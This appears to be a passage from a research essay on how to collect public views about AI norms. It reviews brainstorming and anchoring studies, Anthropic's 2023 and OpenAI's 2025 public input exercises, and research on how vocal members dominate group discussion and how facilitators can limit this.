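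Ticking a box takes little effort, so the students in the internship study may have ticked anything that sounded sensible. Bond and colleagues checked for this by adding an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, when they asked for importance ratings. It averaged 2.9 out of 9, compared with 6.8 for the objectives students had missed and 7.4 for those they had listed themselves, so the students were evidently not rating everything highly.

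Collections of norm statements need a check like this even more, because most of the statements are easy to agree with. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise agreed with most of the statements they voted on. Someone who agrees that an AI system should be respectful may not have been reminded of a value they had forgotten. Organisers who want to know whether reading reminds people of what they care about should ask how important each statement is, and include a few that hardly anyone is likely to care about.

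Another remedy for forgetfulness is to ask more people and combine their answers. Bond and colleagues describe how Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate, a maker of disk drives, about the aims of its new software company. On average, each executive mentioned 14 of the 39 aims on the combined list, yet the managers agreed that the whole list represented what the company wanted.

Pooling works less well for rare views. If two of 100 participants hold a view, and each has a 45% chance of thinking of it unaided, the chance that neither writes it down is 0.55², or about 30%. If 50 participants hold it, somebody will almost certainly write it down. Reminders are therefore most valuable for views that few people hold, but participants are also least likely to see those views in a small sample of other people's statements.

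### When examples narrow a list

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, a later paper by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), examined why people omit so many objectives. Part of the reason is that people stay within a few subjects. The researchers sorted the objectives from their first study into four categories. The average student listed 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. If students had been equally likely to forget objectives in every category, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36.

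Bond and colleagues tested whether a few examples would lead people out of these habitual lines of thought. They gave new MBA students one of three forms, and 158 students completed theirs correctly. One form had only blank lines. Another named five categories, such as professional benefits and personal costs. The third began with four examples: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of core marketing teaching.

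Students who received the examples later ticked an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those who started with blank lines, so the examples seem to have made the lists less complete. Students who received the categories also missed 7.9. They wrote more entries than students with blank lines (12.7 against 9.2), but apparently only because they described the same concerns in more detail.

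Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory experiments, called part-list cueing, in which people who see some of the items on a list recall fewer of the others. Three of the four examples here concerned prestige, which may have kept students thinking about it, so a more varied set might do less harm. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Bond and colleagues do not explain whether printed examples counted as the student's own when students compared their lists with the master list. If they did not, that alone could account for about 2.2 of the 2.9 extra omissions, since students with blank lines thought of 2.2 of the four examples on average by themselves.

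The same paper suggests that people can think of many of the items they left out without reading anyone else's ideas. In its last experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then had a second attempt. Students who were only asked to review their list added an average of 0.55. Others first read that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives and that most can think of more. They added 2.77, and those who also had a target of at least nine added 4.87. Students rated the additions about as important as their first entries.

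When people write good statements after reading other people's, much of the quality may come from making a second attempt rather than from the reading. A high target could lead participants to write norms they don't much believe in, but importance ratings would reveal this.

### Typing ideas together

Most experiments on reading other people's ideas come from brainstorming research. In electronic brainstorming, group members type ideas at the same time and read one another's on a screen. Typing simultaneously avoids production blocking, and reading others' ideas can still prompt new ones.

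Two early studies had encouraging results, but neither shows that reading others' ideas helped anyone. Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992), in *Electronic Brainstorming and Group-Size*, compared typing with talking in groups of 2 to 12 people and found that the advantage of typing grew with group size. That advantage could come from the long wait to speak in a talking group of 12. *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Group Size* (1990) reports that typing groups of 18 produced more and better ideas than groups of nine or three, but one would expect 18 people to have more ideas than three. As with ordinary brainstorming, the fair comparison is with a nominal group, in this case the same number of people typing alone.

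In *Unblocking Brainstorms* (1991), Gallupe and colleagues varied whether people used computers and whether they could share ideas. People who used computers produced more, but interacting groups, whose members could share ideas, did not differ in output from nominal groups, whose members could not. The interacting groups felt better about the process.

Pinsonneault and colleagues (1999), in *Electronic Brainstorming*, then ran an experiment that included conditions that should have favoured electronic groups. It used established groups as well as newly formed ones, anonymous typing, and socially sensitive topics on which anonymity ought to help. Nominal groups did significantly better overall, and at least as well even in the conditions meant to favour electronic groups. Pinsonneault and colleagues called the supposed gains an illusion of productivity, and suspected that it had also misled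 researchers, especially those who judged groups by the members' own impressions.

Dennis and Valacich, in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* (1999), accepted this criticism for small groups, agreeing that the benefits there are an illusion and that people might do better to work separately. They maintained that typing together clearly beats typing alone in large groups. Pinsonneault and colleagues replied in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that the evidence on groups of nine or more was not good enough to establish this.

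Even if Dennis and Valacich are right, the benefit may not fully suit the collection of public views. Members of a large electronic group may do well partly because they don't spend time retyping ideas already on the screen, but repeated ideas would show a developer how common a concern is.

Researchers from both sides of the dispute later worked together on *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis, Pinsonneault and colleagues, 2008). They found that people who saw nobody else's ideas produced more ideas than electronic groups in the first part of the session but fewer in the last part. They concluded that electronic groups are unlikely to benefit from one another's ideas in sessions shorter than 30 minutes. The reason may be that people begin with plenty of ideas of their own, so reading only interrupts them, but need new starting points once they run out.

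Reading also helps when the task is to improve ideas rather than think of new ones. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Nicholas Kohn and colleagues in which 108 students worked in threes at separate computers on ways to improve their university. When the task was to combine existing ideas, groups that shared their work had advantages over people working alone. Reading others' statements might similarly help participants turn a vague rule about honesty into a precise one.

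### Alone first or together first

If reading others' ideas helps most after people have run out of their own, they should begin alone. The evidence mostly supports this. In her dissertation *Hybrid Brainwriting* (2014), Korde tested brainwriting, in which group members exchange ideas on paper. People who alternated between working alone and exchanging ideas produced slightly more ideas when they began alone. In the first study, people who alternated after starting alone also produced more than those who worked alone throughout. In the second and third studies, they produced more than those who exchanged ideas throughout, but not more than those who worked alone.

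Korde and Paulus (2017), in *Alternating individual and group idea generation*, concluded from three experiments that alternating between working alone and working in a group produced the most ideas. The mixed results in the dissertation suggest that the advantage of alternating over working alone is not very dependable. Its advantage over continuous exchange seems more dependable.

The main evidence against having people start alone comes from a high-technology company. In *Asynchronous Brainstorming in an Industrial Setting* (2015), employees who exchanged written ideas and then worked alone did better than those who did the reverse. Even in the first session, people writing in groups tended to produce more ideas than those writing alone. In a second study at the company, employees did better when they worked alone and periodically reviewed the group's ideas than when they exchanged ideas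 throughout.

The employees may have gained from starting together because colleagues with different knowledge could give each other useful leads. That would matter less among members of the public who are saying what they value. But this explanation is a guess, and the result is a reason not to overstate the benefit of starting alone when the only measure is the number of ideas.

Working alone before meeting may also help a group choose good ideas. In a randomised experiment reported in *Enhanced Motivation and Decision Making from Hybrid Creative Problem Solving*, Ahn, van Swol and colleagues (2022) found that groups whose members worked alone and then together picked more high-quality ideas than groups whose members worked alone throughout. Members who worked alone and then together also found the task more attractive and its goal clearer.

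None of these experiments shows conclusively how reading first affects norm statements, since most participants were solving problems. A stronger reason for people to write their norms first is that an organiser who lets them read first can never find out what they would have said before reading anything. Two large public exercises show the practical consequences.

### How Anthropic collected its statements

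Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project required participants to read others' statements before writing their own. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because they had problems with the data in pilots without this filter, even after trying other ways of explaining the subject. The filter probably made participants' statements more relevant, but it excluded people who had not yet heard of AI.

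Participants learned that the exercise would produce rules for training a chatbot. They used a version of Polis in which each person had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. For each statement, they could agree, disagree or pass.

The researchers started the pool with 21 seed statements of their own. In pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. This is probably because few people have ever written a rule for a chatbot, and without examples they can't tell whether to write about its manners, its price or its effect on jobs.

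Seven of the seed statements drew on Anthropic's existing principles. The researchers wrote others to represent a range of views, including one that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and one that it should protect free speech even when it encounters harmful or offensive content. Some seeds described what the AI should do, such as be as helpful as possible, and others described what it should not do, such as say racist things.

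Seeds like these show participants the right form, but they also suggest content. Organisers could separate form from content by taking their examples from another subject. "A librarian should help people find books that she dislikes" shows how long and specific a norm should be, and suggests less about AI than a seed about chatbots does. A pilot would show whether participants can use such examples to write norms about AI.

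Anthropic thinks the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Those first voters read all 21 seeds and little else before they wrote. But if the platform had picked statements at random, someone who arrived when the pool was full would still have read about two seeds among her 30 statements, with only about a one in ten chance of reading none. She would also have read many statements by people who had read the seeds before her. Everyone had to read before writing, so the exercise has no comparison group to show how much the reading affected what people wrote.

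According to Anthropic, the 30-vote rule helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. A participant who comes across her own idea can vote for it instead of writing it again, and anyone who has voted 30 times knows what a statement should look like. The rule also guaranteed plenty of votes. Participants cast 38,252, about 38 each, or between 130 and 140 for every statement that remained.

The drawback of reading others' statements first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. The statements participants read may have narrowed the range of subjects they wrote about, as the four examples seem to have done for the MBA students. The effect could have been smaller here, because 30 statements by many people cover more subjects than four examples about business schools. It could also have been larger, because most participants had thought less about the subject than students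 do about choosing a school.

Participants wrote 1,127 statements, only about 1.1 each. Someone who writes a single statement after voting on 30 is unlikely to have got past their most obvious thoughts, let alone reached the point where other people's ideas help. Reading others' statements first also makes the Chao1 estimate of missing ideas too high, because people avoid repeating what they have read.

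The researchers removed about three quarters of the statements, using criteria they had set in advance. These criteria excluded duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, the researchers reworded a statement instead of removing it. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users.

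Removing a duplicate statement does little harm, but removing the only statement of a view means that later participants cannot vote on it or get ideas from it. The researchers treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not do so, though the statement expresses a contested norm that many people would have voted against. An AI agent with access to email can now report a crime, so organisers today would have less reason to remove the statement. It would be safer to leave such statements in the vote and mark them as impractical afterwards.

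### How OpenAI collected its criteria

In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, about 1,000 participants worked separately, each reviewing between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) described the method in *CoVal* and released the data, which cover 986 requests after cleaning, including one about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy.

For each request, participants ranked four possible answers. A language model had written most of them to represent different opinions about the best reply. Participants then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After that, they could write and rate their own criteria. A criterion is narrower than most norm statements because it describes what a model should do with one request. For the question about basic income, the criteria included giving arguments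 on both sides, citing real trials, and not hinting that poor people are lazy.

Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so if five people asked for evidence from real trials, each had thought of it independently. That repetition is useful information for the developer. In Anthropic's exercise, four of the five might have read the first person's statement and voted for it instead of writing their own.

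The organisers' materials could still influence what participants wrote. Everyone who reviewed a given request had just read the same text, and people who have just compared four answers tend to write about how they differ. If all four left out something important, participants had to notice the omission themselves. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may also have anchored what people wrote. Adding participants does not remove this kind of bias. When people influence one another at random, some of the effects cancel out in a large sample, but a prompt that pushes everyone in the same direction biases a large sample as much as a small one.

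The choice of requests also limited the subjects people were likely to raise. The researchers based the requests on 12 parts of OpenAI's Model Spec where people might reasonably disagree, such as being empathetic and avoiding overstepping.

Concrete cases can reveal people's detailed reasons, which is why OpenAI showed participants examples instead of asking them to comment on the whole Spec. Its participants also wrote far more than Anthropic's did. The cleaned data contain about 15,000 criteria. If six for each request were ready-made, participants wrote roughly 9,000, or about nine each. Part of the difference is that they had up to 20 occasions to write, each with a new request.

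Language models cleaned the entries after collection had ended. They removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a demand to be neutral and also take a side, along with entries such as "+1". A mistake at this stage can lose a criterion, but it can't change what other participants read and write.

The drawback of keeping participants apart is that each criterion they write has only its author's rating. The developer can't tell from an author's 9 whether the other 16 or so people who reviewed the same request would have given the criterion a 9 or a −9. Many people rate the ready-made criteria, so the developer learns more about support for ideas from its own staff and models than for ideas from the public.

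The difference also makes scores hard to interpret. In one scoring method, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 4 on average then scores 8 (4 × 2), which is lower than the 9 given to a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 9, although nobody else has seen it.

A second round could have fixed this. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants for a later study, but asked them to rank new answers. If each had instead rated 20 criteria written by other people, the roughly 9,000 criteria would have gained one or two extra ratings each. Merging duplicates first would have given each criterion more ratings.

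| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | Rules for a chatbot in general | Criteria for a good answer to one request |
| What they read first | At least 30 statements in most cases, some by the organisers | One request, four answers and six ready-made criteria |
| Could others read what they wrote? | Yes, if it passed moderation | No |
| Participants' items per person | About 1.1 before moderation | About 9 after cleaning |
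| Ratings for each item | Between 130 and 140 votes on average | One, by the author |

Anthropic obtained good evidence on how many people support each statement but little on what they would have said unprompted. OpenAI's data provide little evidence on how many people support each criterion that participants wrote. Neither company asked people to write before showing them examples.

### Write, read, write again

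An organiser can get most of the benefits of both independent writing and reading others' statements by having people write first, then read and vote, and then write again. The first list records what people think of unaided. They then read others' statements when their own ideas are running out, which is when Dennis and colleagues found that other people's ideas began to help. The votes show how much support each statement has.

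The first stage needs a clear question and perhaps an example from another subject, so that people understand the task without seeing seed statements about AI. After a few minutes, the organiser can tell participants that most people leave out about half of what matters to them and ask for several more statements. In the experiment with the internship lists, this message produced more than two extra objectives per person. It also doesn't expose participants to other people's opinions.

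A random sample of other people's statements is the easiest choice to defend for the reading stage. Software could instead select statements on subjects a participant has not mentioned, which might do more to help her think of something new, but the organisers would then be deciding what to remind her of.

The platform should store the list each person writes before reading others' statements separately from the one they write afterwards, without overwriting either. A concern that appears in many first lists is one people already had. If it appears only in second lists, people may have forgotten to include it at first, or they may be repeating something they just read, so the organiser should ask about its importance again later.

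Asking people to write before they read has drawbacks. People who have not seen others' statements will write more duplicates, which someone has to merge. Sessions take longer, and some participants will leave without writing anything. Organisers can let people skip the writing stage as long as they record who did.

### How to test the effect of reading

The simplest test would be to have a random half of the participants in an exercise like Anthropic's write statements before they vote, while the rest vote first as usual. Coders would then count the different ideas in equal-sized samples of statements from each half. This test would cost almost nothing to run.

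A fuller experiment would use three groups with the same total writing time:

- people read 30 statements and then write
- people write, read 30 statements and write again
- people write, spend the same time on an unrelated task and write again

The third group is needed because a second attempt helps even when people have read nothing new. If the second group adds no more than the third, reading others' statements has not helped.

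Participants who read before writing should see a fixed set of statements, collected earlier from people who wrote without reading any, because in a live pool each group would soon be reading the others' statements. The researchers would also prepare two versions of the set and assign them at random. Version A might contain several statements about children and none about employers, and version B the reverse.

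If people who read version A write more about children than people who read version B, the reading caused the difference. If they also write as much as the others on other subjects, the reading has probably reminded them of something, but if they write fewer statements on other subjects, it has displaced views they would otherwise have expressed. The researchers would ask people two weeks later, as in the experiment proposed for testing discussion, whether they still cared about what they had added.

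By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 20% to 28% in the share of people who write about children takes about 450 readers of each version. A study that used both versions in both reading groups, plus 450 people who read nothing, would need about 2,250 participants, a little more than Anthropic and OpenAI recruited combined.

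## How vocal members dominate discussion, and how to limit it

Researchers use "dominance" to describe three things: a few people taking up most of the speaking time, one member changing what the others think, and one member deciding how to phrase the group's conclusions. Different people may do these things in the same meeting, so an organiser needs to measure them separately.

### Speaking time, opinions and wording

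In an invented example, eight people spend an hour discussing what a chatbot should do when a child says someone is bullying them. Before and after the discussion, each person privately rates the idea of the chatbot telling the child's parents, from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). The group ends with a list of ten norm statements.

| Participant | Minutes of speech | Share of the talk | Rating before | Rating after | Final statements in their words |
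|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham | 18 | 30% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Priya | 12 | 20% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Dan | 9 | 15% | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Moira | 7 | 12% | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Ellen | 6 | 10% | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Yusuf | 4 | 7% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Carol | 3 | 5% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 2% | 2 | 3 | 0 |

An equal share would be 7.5 minutes, or 12.5% of the talk. Graham took 30%, and he and Priya together took half. Researchers often summarize such a distribution with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone speaks equally and 1 if one person does all the talking. It equals the average difference in speaking time across every pair of members, divided by twice the average speaking time. Here the average difference is 6.43 minutes, so the coefficient is 6.43/15, or 0.43.

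It is harder to tell whether Graham changed anyone's mind. The other seven's average rating rose from 4 before the discussion to 5 after it, a sixth of the way towards his 10. But they might have moved because of something Priya said, or because they had thought about the question for an hour. Organisers get better evidence by assigning people to many tables at random. If people seated with a strong supporter become more favourable than people seated with an opponent, their companions probably caused the difference.

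To measure how much each person controlled the wording, someone has to compare the final statements with a recording of the discussion. Ellen spoke for less than her share of the time, but she typed the list, and seven of the ten statements are in her words. Ben said a chatbot should not tell the parents if they are the ones hurting the child. Ellen typed that it should "consider the child's circumstances", which gives a developer almost nothing to act on. Organisers can find such omissions by asking each person privately whether the list includes what they meant.

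Participants' impressions of how equally a group took part are a poor substitute for counting comments. Dennis, MacKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Observation versus Perception in the Conceptualization and Measurement of Participation Equality*, counted the comments in 33 groups of seven or eight business students and also asked the students how equal participation had been. The two measures shared only 10.8% of their variance. One likely reason is that quiet people who have said all they wanted to say feel they participated fully.

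### Who gets to speak

Women often speak less than men in mixed groups, but the gap depends on the gender mix and on how the group makes its decision. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose the fairest way to redistribute the money its members would later earn from a task. About half the groups had to agree unanimously and the rest decided by majority, all by secret ballot. The discussions were unmoderated and lasted 25 minutes on average. The researchers recorded each person on a separate track to measure exactly how long each one spoke.

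An equal share in these groups was 20%. The average shares were:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a woman alone with four men spoke for about 60% as long as each of them. She spoke more under unanimity, perhaps because the group needed her agreement. But unanimity also helped outnumbered men, and a man alone with four women took 28.9% of the talk. Each woman's share under unanimity stayed at 17% to 18% whatever the gender mix, so each man had more time when there were fewer men.

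Karpowitz and colleagues conclude that having more women in a group helps women under majority rule. This conclusion depends heavily on the eight groups with four women, since the gap was as wide with three women as with one. Each combination had only six to ten groups, and all the participants were white, so exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that women spoke less in most mixed groups. The result held after allowing for whether a person's view matched the majority's, which suggests women were not quiet merely because others had already made their points.

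After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member. Members whose share of the talk was ten percentage points higher got almost 80% more votes. When men outnumbered women, a woman got the most votes or tied for the most in 2 of 16 groups under majority rule and 4 of 16 under unanimity. If gender had made no difference, one would expect four or five groups under each rule, ignoring ties. When women outnumbered men, a woman got the most votes in 11 of 15 groups under majority rule, about as many as expected, but in only 9 of 17 under unanimity, compared with an expected 12 or so.

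Interruptions may explain some of this. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when there were few women and the group decided by majority rule, interruptions went against women on balance. Women who experienced this seemed less influential to themselves and to others.

Status at work or in education has similar effects. Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, studied groups with one high-status and three low-status members. In face-to-face meetings, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a particular decision. People who argued for a decision first had more influence than those who did so later. These inequalities were pronounced only when the high-status member's expertise was relevant to the decision. So if organisers invite an engineer to join a public discussion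 of AI, participants may treat her opinions about what a chatbot should do as technical facts.

People also tend to see whoever talks most as the leader. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020), by Neil MacLaren and colleagues, found that speaking time predicted who emerged as leader in small groups after controlling for intelligence, personality and gender. Men also received about one more leadership vote than women on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021). Silicon Canals describes a later study, led by Andrew Loignon, in which more than 190 people in 38 teams took part in a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Teammates again saw people who spoke more on average as more like leaders.

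Silicon Canals also points out that causation can run the other way, because a group may direct its questions to someone it already respects and put up with her interruptions. MacLaren's statistical method is meant to separate the two directions, but it cannot account for everything that happens in a live conversation. A group may also regard Graham as its leader without agreeing with him about chatbots.

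### Unequal talk does not always change opinions

If privileged people routinely persuaded others to adopt their views, the results of Deliberative Polls should show it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) attributes this format to the political scientist Fishkin. A random sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups with light moderation, and questions experts. Participants privately answer the same questions before and after this process.

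Researchers have combined the results of 21 such polls, which were mostly held in the United States and Britain and had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted a group as dominated on an issue if its average opinion moved towards the initial average of its more advantaged members, meaning men or people with above-median education or income. In the example about bullying, the men's initial average is 5, and the whole group's average rises from 4.75 to about 5.6. This counts as domination by men, of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

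In the actual polls, the average for gender was 0.008, less than a tenth of that. For income it was practically zero. For education it was −0.013, so groups moved very slightly away from the initial opinion of their better-educated members. For every advantage studied, groups moved towards the advantaged members slightly less than half the time.

Discussion did not consistently make group members more alike or more extreme, as critics also expect it to. Opinions within a group drew together in 59.5% of cases, but by a tiny amount on average, and groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45.4% of cases. Participants did change their opinions, with the average person moving by a fifth of the scale on each issue.

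Some of the people who analysed these polls also run them, so they had an interest in a good result. Still, the sample is large, and the averages are so close to zero that another analyst would be unlikely to find strong domination by the same measure. A more serious limitation is that the measure can depend on one person's opinion. In the example, the group counts as dominated by men only because Graham had an extreme opinion. The other three men began with an average rating of 3.3, lower than the women's 4.5. If Priya had held Graham's opinion and talked as much, the same shift might have counted as movement away from the men. The polls are good evidence that men and better-educated people do not generally pull groups towards their own views, but they do not rule out that talkative individuals do.

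Some people can talk much more than others without moving the group's opinion in their direction, for several reasons. Talkative people often disagree with one another. If Graham and Yusuf had each spoken for 20 minutes on opposite sides, they might have left the average where it was. Participants in a Deliberative Poll also get arguments from the briefing material and the experts, so they don't depend on whoever speaks most. They don't have to reach a collective decision, and nobody sees their final answers, so they have little reason to give in. In the polls where researchers measured speaking time, advantaged and disadvantaged people also spoke for about the same length of time.

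Some of the shift towards the more educated members' views could be learning. Lindell cites studies in which people who know less about a subject change their opinions more. *Beyond Polarization* links opinion change to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. If Carol raised her rating because Graham described how a school had failed to act, an organiser would have no reason to prevent that influence.

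These results are less reassuring for an organiser who wants to collect statements. Ben could leave the meeting with his opinion unchanged and record it accurately on a questionnaire, but only if there is a question about it. An organiser who has never thought of dangerous parents will not ask about them, so if Ben stays silent in the meeting, the developer never hears about the problem.

### Facilitators and speaking rules

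A facilitator can invite quiet members to speak, interrupt long speeches and check the wording of a statement with the person who suggested it. Deliberative Polls use moderators and show little domination, but other features of the polls may explain this. Karpowitz and colleagues studied groups without moderators and left the effect of moderation to later research. They also note that moderators often care more about airing a range of views than about equal speaking time, and tend not to think about gender at all. Such a facilitator might be satisfied after hearing arguments for and against telling the parents, even if Carol and Ben have hardly spoken.

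An assistant with a stopwatch can show the facilitator a running total of each person's speaking time. It also helps to have someone other than the main speakers write the list, and to record statements in people's own words, as in the Nominal Group Technique. Otherwise the facilitator may end up in Ellen's position, saying little in the discussion but having a great deal of control over the result.

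Deliberative Polls also firmly discourage participants from announcing which policy they prefer, and they do not allow interim votes or shows of hands. Any facilitator could adopt these rules. Participants talk about consequences instead. For example, someone might say that children will stop confiding in a chatbot that tells their parents, without saying whether she supports the policy. This makes it harder for the group to see which side has more support and join it.

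A speaking round, in which everyone speaks once before open discussion, guarantees that each person is heard. It does less to equalise total speaking time. Suppose the eight people each speak for two minutes, then divide the remaining 44 minutes in the same proportions as before. Graham's share falls from 30% to 25%, and Ben's rises from 2% to 5%. The main benefit is that Ben makes his point early, while there is still time to discuss it.

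Dubrovsky and colleagues found that the first person to argue for a decision has extra influence, so the facilitator should pick the starting person at random and not let the most senior member begin. Having people write down their own points beforehand also makes late speakers less likely to drop an idea because it doesn't fit what they have just heard.

In a timed queue, people ask for a turn and speak in order, each up to a fixed time limit. This prevents interruptions and long speeches. But a queue divides the time only among those who join it, so Graham and Priya will still speak far more than Ben if they rejoin after every turn and he never joins. The organiser can give priority to whoever has spoken least, which moves Ben to the front as soon as he asks for a turn.

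On a video call, software can moderate automatically by managing the speaking queue, timing each speaker and prompting people who have been silent. It should keep time better than a busy human moderator, which matters because people are bad at judging whether participation is equal. It is likely to be worse at telling whether a silent person is shy, bored or satisfied that someone else has made their point. A prompt that everyone can see might embarrass the person, so a private message would be kinder. Holding the discussion online does not seem to increase domination by itself, since the five Deliberative Polls held online had almost the same results as the others.

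A group's decision rule can also encourage people to speak. Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity when men outnumber women, and majority rule when women are a large majority. However, unanimity is a bad rule for compiling a varied list, because a single objection would remove Ben's statement. Letting any member add a statement without the others' consent would be better. Like unanimity, this gives everyone equal power over the result, but it lets them add statements rather than block them. The experiment did not include such a rule, so its effect on speaking time is unknown.

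### Smaller groups and groups of similar people

If the organiser splits the eight people into two groups of four, each person's equal share of the time rises from 7.5 minutes to 15, and Graham can talk over only three people instead of seven. As Boje and Murnighan found, people may also feel freer to contribute in a smaller group. But each group contains fewer different views, and the organiser needs a second facilitator.

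Another option is to group people with others like themselves. In the experiment on redistribution, women talked for longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where women were the majority, while men did not talk for significantly longer in all-men groups. Part of the women's increase comes from the absence of men who could take more than their share of the time. The result also does not show how evenly the women divided the time, and one of them may well have dominated the rest.

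Separate groups make most sense when some participants have power over others, as when Smith and colleagues kept junior ward staff apart from hospital leaders. On the question about bullying, teenagers might speak more openly without parents present. But then neither group would hear the other's concerns, such as why a teenager might want a chatbot to keep a secret or what parents fear. An organiser can have the groups produce statements separately and then meet to explain them to each other.

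### Typing under a pen name

A loud voice or a habit of interrupting gives no advantage in a typed discussion. When the groups that Dubrovsky and colleagues studied made comparable decisions by email, high-status and low-status members participated more equally. Influence also became more equal, because low-status members were now often the first to argue for a decision.

Other researchers did not get the same result. In *Participation Equality and Influence* (1993), Weisband, Schneider and Connolly found that, contrary to their prediction, low-status members of three-person groups did not participate more equally or have more influence by computer than in person. Their later paper, *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), reports three more experiments in which status differences persisted in both settings. Weisband and colleagues suggest that knowing people's status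 matters more than how they communicate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the members of Dubrovsky's groups also met in person and so presumably knew one another's status when they wrote.

Reviews of many experiments suggest that typing makes participation more equal, but its other benefits are less certain. *Leveling the Organizational Playing Field—Virtually* (Rains, 2005) combined 48 experiments on software for group meetings. Groups that used the software had more equal participation and influence, less dominance and more unique ideas than groups that met face to face. *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (Fjermestad, 2004) covered 145 experiments and a wider range of outcomes. The most common result was no difference, but participation tended to be more equal with the software.

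Pen names can make participation even more equal. In the experiment by Dennis, MacKenzie and colleagues, students spent 30 minutes discussing which of nine charitable projects to fund. Some talked, some typed under their real names and some typed under pen names.

| | Talking | Typing, real names | Typing, pen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for number of comments | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
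| Members' rating of equality, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rise in agreement on the ranking | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Students who typed agreed less at the end, and groups with more equal participation were also less satisfied. A committee that has to choose a project might see this as a failure, but it is less of a worry for an organiser who wants to know the range of opinion, because people who still disagree may be reporting their own views more faithfully. However, the Gini coefficient here is based on the number of comments, so five long comments count the same as five that say only "I agree". People may gain influence by writing at length, which an AI system could do for them with no effort.

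Anonymity also hides things others might want to know. In their 1993 review *Social Impacts of Electronic Mail in Organizations*, Garton and Wellman warn that email can make differences in expertise, as well as social status, less noticeable. If Ben is a social worker who has seen parents punish a child for asking for help, the group has good reason to take his warning seriously. He can mention his job without giving his name, though in a small town this might identify him. People are also ruder in text. Garton and Wellman describe a study in which 54 students produced 34 instances of swearing, insults and name-calling by email, and none face to face. A moderator who removes insults is therefore useful even when nobody has to wait for a turn.

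### What equal turns cannot fix

Dominance is easy to confuse with production blocking because both leave people silent. If all eight people in the example spoke for 7.5 minutes, nobody would dominate, but each would still spend 52.5 minutes unable to speak. Silent writing deals with both problems while people are producing statements, but both return once the group discusses what they wrote.

Neither equal turns nor silent writing protects a minority in a vote. Suppose seven of the eight want a chatbot to always tell the parents, and only Ben wants an exception for parents who are hurting the child. Equal turns would give him 7.5 minutes to explain why, and silent writing would put the exception on the list in his own words. If the group then keeps only what a majority supports, he still loses seven votes to one.

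## What face-to-face and online discussion add

Some ideas are lost when people discuss a question as a group, and talkative people have an advantage, so organisers need a good reason to include discussion. The usual argument for it is that people learn facts, hear why others disagree and notice when two things they want conflict. They can then replace a vague statement with a more exact one.

Suppose a participant writes that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, should always ask before it acts. Someone objects that using an agent that asks about every step takes longer than doing the job yourself. The participant then revises her statement to say that an agent should ask before it spends money or sends a message, but not before it looks something up. The second version is far more useful to a developer, and the participant might never have written it alone.

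Few researchers have checked whether discussion makes statements more varied. Most have instead measured how participants' ratings of ready-made proposals change, how much participants learn, or how much they enjoy the session.

### The Community Forums

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have held several large Community Forums on how AI should behave. These are Deliberative Polls, in which participants rate the same proposals before and after the event. Participants meet in groups by video, and software manages the queue of speakers.

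*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum, and a 2025 report with the same title by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab covers the next one. The Lab (2026) reports on a forum about AI glasses and other wearable devices. It also ran a forum with six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, which it describes in *People Shaping AI*.

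| Forum | Subject | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | 1,108 |
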